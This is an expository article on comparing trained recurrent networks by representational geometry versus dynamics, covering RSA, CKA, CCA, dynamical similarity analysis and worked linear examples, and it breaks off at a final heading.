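# When Representational Geometry and Dynamics Disagree in Comparisons of Trained Networks

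## How networks are compared by their states and by their dynamics

A recurrent neural network has units that feed back into one another, so its activity at each moment depends partly on its activity a moment earlier. Machine-learning researchers train these networks on sequential data. Neuroscientists train them on the tasks they give animals, to get a model of a brain circuit whose workings they can examine. Two networks trained on the same task, with different random starting weights or different architectures, often perform equally well. They may still compute their answers differently, and their outputs alone cannot show whether they do. The same problem arises when researchers compare a model with brain recordings, or one animal's brain with another's.

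Researchers can compare networks by their patterns of internal activity or by the rules that determine how one pattern leads to the next. Most standard measures compare the patterns. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) argues that recurrent networks compute through changes in their activity over time, and that comparisons should therefore examine those changes.

### States and the rule that moves them

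At each time step a recurrent network combines its previous state with the new input:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

Here h(t) is the state, the list of all unit activities at step t, and x(t) is the input. In the simplest kind of network, the next state is F(h, x) = tanh(Wh + Ux + b). W contains the weights of the recurrent connections among the units, U contains the input weights, b is a constant offset, and tanh squashes each result to between −1 and 1. A network of 50 units has a state of 50 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. This is the state space described in Chung and Abbott's review *Neural population geometry* (2021).

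A playground swing follows a rule of the same form. Its state is two numbers, the angle of the ropes and how fast that angle is changing, and a parent's pushes are its input. As the swing moves, its state traces a trajectory, which for an unpushed swing is a spiral because friction gradually reduces the motion. The flow field is a set of arrows, one for every combination of angle and speed, showing how the swing would move from there. It includes states the swing never reached. Hanging still is a fixed point because a swing at rest stays at rest. It is also an attractor because the swing returns there after a small disturbance. If the seat hung from rigid bars, balancing exactly upright would be a fixed point too, but not an attractor.

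For a network under constant input x, a fixed point is a state h with F(h, x) = h, and researchers usually also count states where the network changes very slowly. Attractors can contain more than one state. Chung and Abbott describe a long tradition of linking fixed points to memory, lines of fixed points to accumulating evidence, and closed loops to rhythm.

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state. Near a fixed point, a small displacement d follows d(t) ≈ J d(t−1). Displacements shrink in some directions if J has an eigenvalue with magnitude below 1, grow in some directions if it has one with magnitude above 1, and rotate if it has a complex pair. Suppose the swing near rest has a complex pair with magnitude 0.98 and angle 0.3 radians. Each step then rotates the displacement by 0.3 radians and shrinks it by 2%. A full swing back and forth takes about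 21 steps, and each is about a third smaller than the one before.

A photograph of a swing does not capture its state, because it shows the angle but not whether the seat is moving up or down. Chung and Abbott explain that in a closed system the state determines its own rate of change, so trajectories cannot cross. When recorded trajectories do cross, the record is missing something, such as an unmeasured unit or an outside input. Their review cites an application of this idea to a cycling task, in which trajectories came close to crossing much less in the primary motor cortex than in the primary sensory cortex or the muscles. That fits the view that the motor cortex generates the movement while the other two respond to input from elsewhere. The shape of activity can therefore provide some evidence about dynamics, but only along the paths the system took.

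### Scores computed from states

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* cites a review that documented well over 30 ways to score how similar two sets of states are. Ostrow and colleagues list five as current practice: RSA, CKA, Procrustes analysis, SVCCA and linear regression.

All five start from the same kind of data. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records their states at the same moments, and makes these states the columns of a matrix, X for one network and Y for the other. Each row holds one unit's values, from which the researcher subtracts that unit's mean. Column 12 of X and column 12 of Y must come from the same moment of the same trial, but row 7 of X and row 7 of Y can belong to unrelated units. Below, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

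Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with distances. It tabulates the distance between every pair of states in each network, so that 100 states give 4,950 distances, and correlates the two tables:

RSA = corr(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖) over all pairs i < j

A high score means that moments far apart in one network's state space tend to be far apart in the other's.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products in place of distances. The table XᵀX holds the dot product of every state with every other, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such tables, each read as one long list. That works out to

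CKA = ‖XYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

and runs from 0 to 1. Directions in which the states vary widely contribute most to the dot products, so a few of them can decide the score.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance lays one cloud of states over the other. It is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection C:

d = min ‖X − CY‖ over all C with CᵀC = I

If one network has fewer units, its matrix is padded with rows of zeros. The minimum is exactly d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσ, where the σ are the singular values of XYᵀ, the strengths of the directions that the two clouds share. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these σ, so the strongest shared directions weigh more heavily in CKA than in Procrustes distance.

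Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) drops the shape of the cloud and searches for shared signals. It picks a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(aᵀX, bᵀY) over all weights a and b

CCA then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is usually the average of the correlations. A signal that accounts for a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the dominant one, even though it may be noise. SVCCA, the singular vector version, therefore discards the low-variance directions before running CCA.

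Linear predictivity is ordinary regression from one network's states to the other's:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − WX‖² / ‖Y‖² over all matrices W

Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in network Y's states that the best linear map from network X's states accounts for. It is not symmetric, because a network that carries many signals may predict a simpler network well even when the reverse prediction is poor.

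The measures differ in which changes to one network's states leave the score unchanged. The table covers three changes: rotating or reflecting the cloud of states, scaling it uniformly, and applying any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others but cannot flatten any.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
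| RSA, with Euclidean distances | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | changes | can change |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Linear predictivity, change to the predicting network | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Linear predictivity, change to the predicted network | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

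Some entries depend on how the measure is computed. Many users of RSA replace Euclidean distance with one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. Computing the correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average over units. A rotation changes that average, so it can change the score. Procrustes distance becomes insensitive to scale if the fit may also resize and shift the cloud. *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding*, a study of mouse visual cortex, uses such a version, which runs from 0 to 1. SVCCA loses the invariance of CCA because stretching the states changes which directions SVCCA keeps in its first step.

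Measures that ignore rotations, usually on the grounds that no set of axes is privileged across networks, can miss differences in what individual units do. A rotation can turn ten units that each respond to one digit into ten units that each respond a little to every digit, with all distances intact. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and added a training term that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed near 98.5%. Compared with ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA, while ordinary networks compared with each other scored 0.958 and 0.976. A measure of how the units are arranged fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, with 28.2% correct against 31.8%. These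 classifiers are not recurrent, so the result concerns how units are organised, not dynamics.

Every formula above is also invariant to the order of the states, which is a more serious problem for recurrent networks. Shuffling the columns of X and Y in the same way scrambles the order of moments within each trial but keeps them matched across the two networks, and the formulas still return the same values.

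### Comparisons of the flow

A researcher with full access to a trained network can search its flow field for features such as fixed points. A common method holds the input constant, starts from many recorded states, and adjusts each by gradient descent until its speed, measured as ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², is close to zero. The resulting fixed points become the nodes of a graph. Depending on the study, the edges join either neighbouring fixed points or fixed points between which an input moves the network.

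In the three-bit flip-flop task, a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the last pulse on each. Ostrow and colleagues describe the solution as eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of remembered values. A pulse that changes one value moves the state along an edge to another corner. The corners and edges form a graph, and two networks match if relabelling the nodes turns one graph into the other, even if the cube is skewed in either network's state space.

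Such a graph shows where a network can rest but not how quickly it settles. To compare settling speeds, researchers compute the Jacobian at matching fixed points and compare the eigenvalues. With an eigenvalue of 0.98, a displacement shrinks to roughly a third of its size in about 50 steps; with 0.5, it takes between one and two. If an invertible linear map C changes the states, the Jacobian becomes CJC⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so stretching and squeezing do not affect this comparison. But the comparison describes the flow only near fixed points. It can also require deliberately disturbing the system, which, as Ostrow and colleagues point out, may be impossible in an experiment or with data already collected.

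### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow and colleagues designed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to work from recorded trajectories alone. It condenses each network's dynamics into one matrix and compares the matrices.

A matrix can only describe a linear rule, and trained networks are nonlinear. Koopman operator theory addresses this by adding suitable functions of the state as extra coordinates, so that the rule becomes linear. For example, suppose a system of two numbers changes at each step by u → 0.9u and v → 0.5v + u². The u² term makes the system nonlinear. Adding w = u² as a third coordinate turns the rule into u → 0.9u, v → 0.5v + w and w → 0.81w, which is linear. An exact description generally needs infinitely many extra coordinates, so in practice researchers use a finite number that predicts well.

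DSA gets its extra coordinates by delay embedding, which places past observations beside the present one:

[x(t), x(t−τ), x(t−2τ), …, x(t−pτ)]

where x now stands for the recorded activity, τ for the interval between snapshots and p for the number of delays. Photographs of the swing show what this adds. One picture leaves the direction of motion open, but two pictures taken a moment apart reveal it. A theorem by Takens generalises the point: with enough delays, even a partial record can reconstruct the full system up to a smooth relabelling.

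DSA then finds the strongest r directions in the embedded data, rescales them to equal variance, and uses linear regression to find the matrix A that best predicts the coordinates v at the next step, v(t+1) ≈ A v(t). For the flip-flop networks, Ostrow and colleagues first reduced the activity to ten principal components, then used 75 delays and kept 100 directions, which gave a 100 × 100 matrix for each network. The two networks may differ in their number of units, but r must be the same for both. Because the fit can use single trials instead of averages, a little noise helps by pushing the state off its usual path, so that its later movement reveals more of the flow field.

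Let A₁ and A₂ be the fitted matrices of the two networks. The DSA distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C

The rotation appears on both sides of A₂ because a change of axes affects the coordinates of both the current state and the next one. Suppose v(t+1) = A₂ v(t), and let z = Cv be the same state in rotated axes. Then z(t+1) = C v(t+1) = C A₂ v(t) = C A₂ C⁻¹ z(t). Read from right to left, the product C A₂ C⁻¹ converts a state to the old axes, moves it one step and converts it back to the new axes.

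The August 2023 preprint of *Beyond Geometry* explains that rotating on one side only would alter the dynamics. Suppose every arrow in a flow field points toward a fixed point, and C is a half-turn. Multiplying by C on the left alone turns each arrow in place, so they all point away and the stable fixed point becomes unstable. Multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right as well rotates the arrows' positions along with their directions, so they still point toward the fixed point.

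No formula gives the best C directly, so DSA searches for it by gradient descent. In the original experiments, the distance levelled off after roughly 200 iterations. Users often report the distance as an angle between A₁ and the rotated A₂. Ostrow and colleagues give its range as 0 to π, whereas the *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a set of simulated datasets and quality metrics for models of neural activity, gives 0 to π/2. The formula allows π, which is the angle between the identity matrix and its negative under any rotation. In practice, scores often fill only part of the range, and the *Toolkit* puts more weight on relative distances than on absolute ones.

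Ostrow and colleagues tested whether DSA needs both of its first two steps. They trained a plain recurrent network and a gated recurrent unit, which has learned gates on its memory, to produce sine waves of various frequencies. The two networks were dissimilar under Procrustes distance, with or without delay embedding, and under DSA without the delays. They were highly similar only under the full procedure. The test covered a single pair of networks, but it shows that adding delays to a geometric measure is not enough to make it a dynamical one.

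The *Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (DSA) package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, keeps the original procedure as a special case and now supports other embeddings and linear fits. It also includes InputDSA, a 2025 extension that fits one matrix to the recurrent contribution and another to the input drive. The original DSA does not separate the two, so it can score similar networks as different merely because they receive different inputs.

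### Topological conjugacy

If DSA returns zero, then A₁ = C A₂ C⁻¹, and the two fitted systems are the same up to a change of axes. Mathematicians have a much broader notion of sameness. Two systems with update rules f and g are topologically conjugate if a relabelling h, continuous and reversible with a continuous inverse, satisfies

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x

When two systems are conjugate, a relabelling h translates the states of the first into states of the second, and taking a step in the first system and then translating gives the same state as translating first and then taking a step in the second. Conjugate systems have matching fixed points, cycles and stability, but their distances, angles and speeds can differ. For example, the rule that halves a number and the rule that divides it by three are conjugate. For positive numbers, h(x) = x^1.585 translates between them because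 2^1.585 ≈ 3. For negative numbers, h applies the same power to the absolute value and keeps the minus sign.

DSA is stricter: linear fits to the halving rule and the division by three give 0.5 and 0.33, and no rotation can turn one into the other. Restricting C to rotations and reflections also separates some matrices that have identical eigenvalues but different transients, such as how much a state grows before it decays. For users who care only about conjugacy, Ostrow and colleagues suggest letting C be any invertible matrix. The recommendation on the PyPI page is to compare only the eigenvalues, using the smallest total movement that carries one set onto the other. Both options ignore differences in transients but still detect differences in speed, so the two rules would remain different.

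### False positives and false negatives

Ostrow and colleagues attribute two errors to geometric measures. One is the false positive, in which a measure scores systems with different dynamics as similar. This can happen when two networks pass through the same states for different reasons, as when one swing moves freely and a hand guides another through exactly the same motion. Because their trajectories coincide, any measure computed from the states will score them as identical. A nudge would separate them, since the free swing would continue from its new position while the hand would bring the other back to its original course.

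A false negative occurs when a comparison scores systems with equivalent dynamics as different. Ostrow and colleagues mention differences in sampling as one cause. Two recordings may cover different neurons of one circuit and so trace different shapes. Bending the state space also changes the shape but not the underlying dynamics, just as filming a swing through a distorting lens changes its path in the picture but not how it moves.

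Both names make sense only if dynamics are the standard of truth. A researcher who wants to know what a linear readout could extract from a network's states has good reason to care about their geometry, and for that purpose a difference in shape between two conjugate networks is a meaningful result. The published version of *Beyond Geometry* calls dynamical similarity "the preferred lens" for comparing neural systems. The preprint had recommended using DSA together with shape analyses to judge how well a model fits data. That advice is safer because DSA can also produce false positives and false negatives.

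## Small linear systems that separate states from dynamics

Systems with one or two units are small enough to work out by hand, and they already show several reasons why comparisons of states and of dynamics can disagree. Most of the examples below have the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b(t)

where A x(t) is the recurrent contribution and b(t) is the input drive. The Jacobian of such a system is A at every state, so a perturbation d becomes A⁴d after four steps, whatever the input.

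### Time order

Suppose two networks have one unit each. The first network's unit halves its activity at every step, going from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The second network's unit divides its activity by three at every step, going from 81 to 27, 9, 3 and 1. With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two series, which here is 0.978.

Reversing both recordings keeps the same states paired, 16 with 81 and 8 with 27, so CKA stays at 0.978 and RSA and Procrustes distance do not change. But the activity now grows instead of decaying, doubling at each step in one network and tripling in the other. The best one-step rule, x(t+1) = a x(t), has multipliers of 0.5 and 0.33 in the original order and 2 and 3 in the reversed order, so the gap between the two networks' multipliers widens from 0.17 to 1. For a single unit, that gap is the DSA distance without delays. No multiplier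 fits a scrambled order such as 4, 1, 16, 2, 8 well. The best one is about 0.25, which predicts 0.25 at the step where the series jumps from 1 to 16.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance index everything by experimental condition and take the set of conditions as given. In a recurrent network, the conditions are the moments of a trial, and their order is lost. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the fact that researchers first developed this kind of comparison for feedforward networks, where it is reasonable to treat samples as independent. The defining feature of a dynamical system is that each state depends on earlier ones.

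Chen and colleagues add that comparing trajectories matched in time can still reveal some differences in dynamics. Reversing only the second recording pairs the first recording's 16 with 1 instead of 81, and CKA drops to 0.44. Geometric scores therefore depend on how the two networks' states line up in time, but reordering both recordings in the same way does not change them.

*Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, this one involving noise. Two neurons start at zero and, two steps later, have the same bell-shaped spread of activity across trials, with standard deviation σ. The first neuron makes a tiny random move of typical size ε, then multiplies it by σ/ε. The second stays at zero for the first step and makes its whole random jump at the last. Seeing the first step lets an observer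 predict the first neuron's final activity exactly, but doesn't help predict the second's. Both average trajectories are flat, so the Procrustes distance between them is zero. The Wasserstein distance, which here treats each trial as a list of numbers with no temporal order, equals ε and so approaches zero as ε shrinks. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues proposed a causal version that allows only matchings consistent with the order of events, and this distance stays large however small ε is.

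### Input drive

The next three systems have one unit each and differ in their recurrent weight a. Each receives a different input, and all three start at 0.

| a | Inputs at the four steps | States | Unit perturbation after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.07 |

The three systems have identical states, but recurrence and input contribute different amounts to them. At the last step, recurrence contributes 1.5 and input 2.5 in the system with a = 0.5, while recurrence contributes 3.6 and input 0.4 in the system with a = 1.2. A disturbance to the state decays when a = 0.5, persists when a = 1 and grows when a = 1.2.

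The input b(t) = x*(t+1) − a x*(t) makes the system follow any desired path x*, whatever the value of a. Ostrow and colleagues used a matrix version of this formula to give three decision circuits the same average trajectories.

Even a dynamical measure cannot tell the three systems apart from their recorded states alone. A one-step fit that leaves out the input gives the same wrong multiplier for all three, 20/14 or about 1.43, which implies that a unit perturbation would grow to 4.16. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, warned that external forcing corrupts the dynamics that such fits recover. They proposed regressing the next state on the current state and the measured input together. With the numbers in the table, this recovers the correct multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.2 exactly. InputDSA likewise uses separate matrices for recurrence and input.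 This approach suits trained networks, because the researcher chooses their inputs, but in a brain recording the input to the recorded area is often unknown.

Trial-to-trial variation can sometimes help when the input is missing. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues write the average trajectory of a noisy linear system as m(t) = A m(t−1) + b(t), which reveals only the sum of recurrence and input. The covariance of the states around that average follows a different equation:

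P(t) = A P(t−1) Aᵀ + ΣΣᵀ

Here Σ determines the size and direction of the noise, and the input b does not appear. If independent noise of variance 1 enters the three systems at every step, the variance across trials after four steps is 1.33, 4 and 7.50.

This separates the systems only if their noise is alike. If the first two systems have stronger noise that increases from step to step, their variances can match those of the third at every step. The systems still differ in how well a deviation at one step predicts the deviation at the next. The correlation between deviations at the third and fourth steps is 0.39 for a = 0.5, 0.78 for a = 1 and 0.93 for a = 1.2. A measure must compare states across time to detect this difference.

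### States the network never visits

Matching the inputs does not remove the ambiguity. Consider two networks of two units each, with these recurrent matrices:

A₁ = diag(1, 0.5) and A₂ = diag(1, 1.5)

Both networks start at (0, 0) and receive an input of 1 to the first unit at each step, so both pass through (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). But if a perturbation sets the second unit to 1, its activity four steps later is 0.0625 in the first network and 5.06 in the second.

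Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, worked out what a single experiment can reveal about a linear system. They define the visible subspace as the smallest set of directions that contains the starting state and the input directions and that the dynamics never leave. For a starting state x₀ and input weights B, it is the span of

[x₀ B], A[x₀ B], A²[x₀ B], …

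In the two-unit example, the visible subspace is the first axis. Ulusarslan and colleagues proved that, if the inputs are varied enough, all linear systems consistent with the experiment have the same input weights and the same dynamics within the visible subspace. Outside it, they can differ arbitrarily. With n units and k visible dimensions, n(n−k) numbers remain free. In the example, these are the two entries in the second column of the matrix. One sets how the second unit affects itself, and the other sets how it affects the first unit, so a push to the silent second unit might also spread to the visible first one.

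They then simulated ten-dimensional systems with five to ten of the dimensions visible. From noise-free data, three standard fitting methods recovered the visible part almost exactly. Their estimates of the full system still had errors, which shrank as more dimensions became visible. Whether one experiment could identify the full system also depended heavily on the starting state. In random systems with 30% to 70% of the possible connections, one experiment was enough in 27% of cases when each coordinate of the starting state had a one-in-four chance of being nonzero, and in 100% of cases when every coordinate was nonzero.

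The argument extends to nonlinear networks. If two noiseless networks receive the same inputs and their states match exactly, after a rotation if necessary, then at each step both update rules turn the same previous state and input into the same new state. The match therefore fixes the update rule F only at the combinations of state and input that occurred, but stability depends on the Jacobian, and so on what F does to nearby states.

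In a linear network, visiting enough independent directions settles the matter, because the rule there determines the rule everywhere. A nonlinear network offers no such guarantee. Take

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + (c/2π) sin(2πx(t))

The sine is zero at every whole number, so a system that starts at 0 passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4 for any value of c. The slope of the rule at those states is 1 + c. With c = −0.5, a very small perturbation shrinks to 0.0625 of its size in four steps, and with c = 0.5 it grows by a factor of 5.06. The two-unit example has the same factors, but here the unvisited states lie between the visited ones on a single axis.

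The data constrain the rule only in the regions they cover, although trained networks seldom have rules that wiggle this way between data points, and recordings from many trials leave smaller gaps. *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems* (2026) accounts for this limit in nonlinear systems by aiming to recover the rule only in the regions that the process visits, measured by the expected share of time it spends in each. Noise, varied starting states and deliberate perturbations enlarge those regions.

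A difference in dynamics in a region that the network never enters has no effect on its behaviour. It matters for predicting how the network will respond to a disturbance or a new input. If the two-unit networks start at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), their trajectories separate at the first step.

### Components with little variance

In the previous example, the second unit had no variance. A component with a little variance does appear in the states, but it may barely affect the score. Suppose the first unit in each of two networks carries the same signal, with variance 100, while the second unit in each carries a signal of variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Only one of the two signals in each network is shared, but it accounts for 99% of the variance.

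| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 |
| Cosine of the Procrustes angle | 0.990 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.91 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping at least 99% of the variance | 1 |

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain the gap between CKA and CCA. Linear CKA sums the squared overlaps between the two networks' principal components, weighting each by the variances of both components. After normalization, this gives 100 × 100 / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999, here. Mean CCA weights the perfect correlation and the zero correlation equally, which gives 0.5.

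The other rows fall between these two treatments, apart from SVCCA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes projection-weighted CCA as giving more weight to agreement along high-variance directions. Here the weights are proportional to the standard deviations, 10 and 1, so the score is 10/11. SVCCA applies a cutoff instead. The shared signal holds 99.01% of the variance, just enough for SVCCA to discard the unrelated signal and return a perfect score. If the unrelated signal had a variance of 2, the shared signal would fall below the cutoff, so SVCCA would keep both and the score would drop to 0.5.

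The ratio of the small variance to the large one is 0.01. The Procrustes cosine falls short of 1 by about this ratio, and CKA by about its square, 0.0001. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that when a researcher perturbs one principal component, the effect on CKA depends on the square of that component's variance, while the effect on the Procrustes cosine is linear in the variance.

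Kornblith and colleagues have a good argument for weighting by variance. If the shared signal had a variance of 1 and the unrelated signals a variance of 100, mean CCA would still be 0.5, even though the networks would share only a minor part of their activity, while CKA would be 0.0001. They also tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different random starting weights. For a given layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. This was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA and 1.4% with mean CCA. But these were feedforward networks, and in a recurrent network a faint signal at one moment can determine a strong one later.

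In a model of the motor cortex by Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, activity first builds up along a preparatory axis and then rotates by a quarter turn onto a readout axis, where it drives movement. They compared this system with one that contained only the readout activity. As they scaled down the preparatory activity, the Procrustes distance between the two systems fell to zero, while the DSA distance levelled off.

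### One rotation in different shapes

Most of the examples so far have been false positives for geometry, in which systems that behave differently get high scores. Two systems with two units each illustrate the reverse case. The first rotates its state by 18 degrees per step, so it traces a circle in 20 steps. The second follows the same rotation with its first axis stretched tenfold, which turns the circle into an ellipse. If R is the rotation matrix and S = diag(10, 1), the second system has the matrix SRS⁻¹. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvalues, and the systems are conjugate through the change of coordinates S.

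The circle has equal variance along both axes, whereas the variances of the ellipse are in the ratio 100 to 1. Linear CKA is therefore

(100 + 1) / (√2 × √(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71

More stretching would hardly lower it, since the limit is 1/√2, or about 0.707. CCA is 1, because an invertible linear map does not affect it. DSA also gives the correct distance of zero, but only because of its preprocessing. Ostrow and colleagues limited DSA to rotations and reflections to make the search easier, and none of these turns R into SRS⁻¹, so comparing the two matrices directly gives a distance of about 2.8. The distance falls to zero when DSA rescales the recorded directions to equal variance before the fit, which turns the ellipse back into a circle.

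A nonlinear relabelling can also lower the CCA score without changing the dynamics. Suppose the original rotation runs on three trials that start at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from the centre. The relabelling leaves states within distance 4 unchanged and rotates states at distance 5 or more by a half-turn about the centre. Between those distances, the angle increases gradually from zero to a half-turn. This map is continuous and reversible. Each state's angle of rotation depends only on its distance from the centre, so applying the map before or after the 18-degree step gives the same result. The relabelled system therefore has the same update rule as the original.

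But every state on the outer circle has changed sign. In the covariance between the two systems, the inner circles contribute in proportion to 3² + 4² = 25 and the outer one in proportion to −5² = −25. The total is zero, so CCA and linear CKA are also zero. This is a false negative about the dynamics, since the two systems follow the same rule, but it is accurate about linear readouts, because no weighted sum of units in one system correlates with any weighted sum in the other.

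Invertible relabelling doesn't affect mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of states reduces uncertainty about another. Kornblith and colleagues consider using it to compare networks but reject it because in a fully invertible network it would be the same for every pair of layers. Chen and colleagues instead learn a smooth relabelling that lines up the arrows of two flow fields. They tested this method on two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining rhythm, whose closed loops differ by a nonlinear warp. The average cosine between the arrows was 0.904 after the best linear alignment they found and 0.971 after a nonlinear one.

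DSA's rescaling does not solve the nonlinear problem in general. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) took a linear rule that pulls every number between 0 and 1 toward one half, and relabelled the numbers with a smooth map that adds a sine-shaped ripple. The original and relabelled systems are conjugate by construction, yet the DSA distance, adjusted for the size of the matrices, rose from zero with no ripple to between 0.5 and 0.8 with a pronounced one. The ripple spreads some states apart and crowds others together. Such a relabelling generally does not act as a rotation on the Koopman coordinates, so DSA's search does not find it.

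## Three decision circuits with the same average trajectories

Researchers studying the prefrontal cortex of monkeys used the input to match trajectories on a larger scale, building three model circuits that reach decisions in different ways but produce the same activity when averaged over trials. Ostrow and colleagues later used these circuits to test DSA, and Nejatbakhsh and colleagues made them harder to tell apart.

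The monkeys watched a noisy moving pattern, judged its direction and reported their choice with an eye movement. Each moment of motion is unreliable evidence, so combining evidence over time makes the judgment more accurate. Each model circuit has two units, and the first unit's activity rises for one choice and falls for the other.

### Three ways to combine evidence

The first circuit is bistable, meaning that it has two stable fixed points, one for each choice. The preprint by Ostrow and colleagues gives its equations:

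dx₁/dt = a x₁³ + b x₁ + u + noise

dx₂/dt = c x₂ + u + noise

The input u is 0.1 or −0.1 throughout a trial, depending on which choice the evidence favours. The coefficients vary across circuits, with a between −5 and −3, b between 4 and 7, and c between −4 and −2. When a = −4, b = 5.5 and there is no input, the first unit has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones at about 1.17 and −1.17. A small push away from 0 grows until the state settles at one of the stable points. Early evidence affects the choice most, because the state is already close to a stable point when later evidence arrives.

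The second circuit has a line attractor. When its second unit is at 0, every value of the first unit is a fixed point, so the circuit adds up the evidence and keeps the total, weighting early and late evidence equally.

The third circuit has a single stable point at the origin. Its first unit follows dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ plus input, so the effect of old evidence leaks away and recent evidence counts most. A burst of misleading motion at the start of a trial would affect the bistable circuit most and this one least. Ostrow and colleagues call the three strategies unstable, stable and leaky integration.

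### Tuning the input

To match the averages, Ostrow and colleagues first simulated the bistable circuit and recorded its average trajectory ȳ(t) for each choice. They then simulated the other two circuits in small time steps of length Δ = 0.01, with the input

û(t) = −A x̄(t) + (ȳ(t+1) − x̄(t)) / Δ

Here A is the recurrent matrix and x̄(t) is the circuit's current average. The first term cancels the recurrent contribution to the average, and the second moves the average to its target for the next step. All trials with the same choice receive the same input.

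This input has to supply much of the drive that recurrence supplies in the bistable circuit. With a = −4, b = 5.5 and no noise, the first unit of the bistable circuit receives an input of 0.1 throughout. To follow the same path, the first unit of the leaky circuit needs an input that already has the time course of a decision, even though the evidence is constant. That input starts at 0.1, climbs to about 2.9 while the activity is rising fastest, and settles at 0.59, where it offsets the leak.

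### Deviations from the average

Single trials contain information that the average lacks. Write M = I + ΔA for the matrix that moves the state one step. Substituting the tuned input into the update rule gives

x(t+1) = ȳ(t+1) + M (x(t) − x̄(t)) + noise

If d(t) is a trial's deviation from the average, this becomes

d(t+1) = M d(t) + noise

The input cancels because it was the same on every trial. Noise continually perturbs the state by small amounts, and how these perturbations grow or shrink reveals the recurrent dynamics. The prefrontal researchers call this rule for the deviations the residual dynamics. The bistable circuit is nonlinear, so the Jacobian at the average state replaces A, and the rule holds only for small deviations.

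The table shows what remains of a small deviation in the first unit after 20 steps, again with a = −4 and b = 5.5.

| Circuit | Early in the trial | After the average has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Bistable | 2.9 times as large | 0.09 times as large |
| Line attractor | unchanged | unchanged |
| Single stable point | 0.90 times as large | 0.90 times as large |

The bistable circuit first amplifies deviations and then suppresses them, so no single matrix describes its residual dynamics. The researchers therefore fitted a separate matrix for each time and choice, and compared the resulting flow fields with the effective flow fields, which combine recurrence and input. Near the start of the trajectory for one choice, the average cosine between the arrows of two circuits was as follows.

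| Pair of circuits | Effective dynamics | Residual dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Bistable and line attractor | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Bistable and single stable point | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Line attractor and single stable point | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Residual dynamics leave out part of the flow field, because subtracting the average also removes any drift that all trials share, including drift that recurrence causes. A deviation of zero stays at zero by definition, so the residual dynamics always have a fixed point at the average state, wherever the circuit's real fixed points lie. Locating the real fixed points requires knowing the input.

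In recordings, the method also depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose a brain area has no recurrence but receives input from another area, whose fluctuations keep 90% of their size from one step to the next. Deviations in the recorded area will then also persist at 90%, as if it had recurrent dynamics. Measurement error instead makes deviations seem to decay too fast. To correct this, the researchers predicted each deviation from earlier ones and used the prediction in place of the noisy measurement.

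In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the residual dynamics changed over the trial but remained stable. This is evidence against a bistable circuit like the one above in the recorded area, since such a circuit would amplify deviations early in the trial. Persistent input fluctuations are unlikely to explain the result, because they generally make dynamics look less stable than they are. The analysis also suggested that inputs from other areas cause the strong rotations of prefrontal activity during eye movements. Someone who analyzed only the average trajectories could easily have attributed these rotations to recurrence.

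### DSA on the noisy trials

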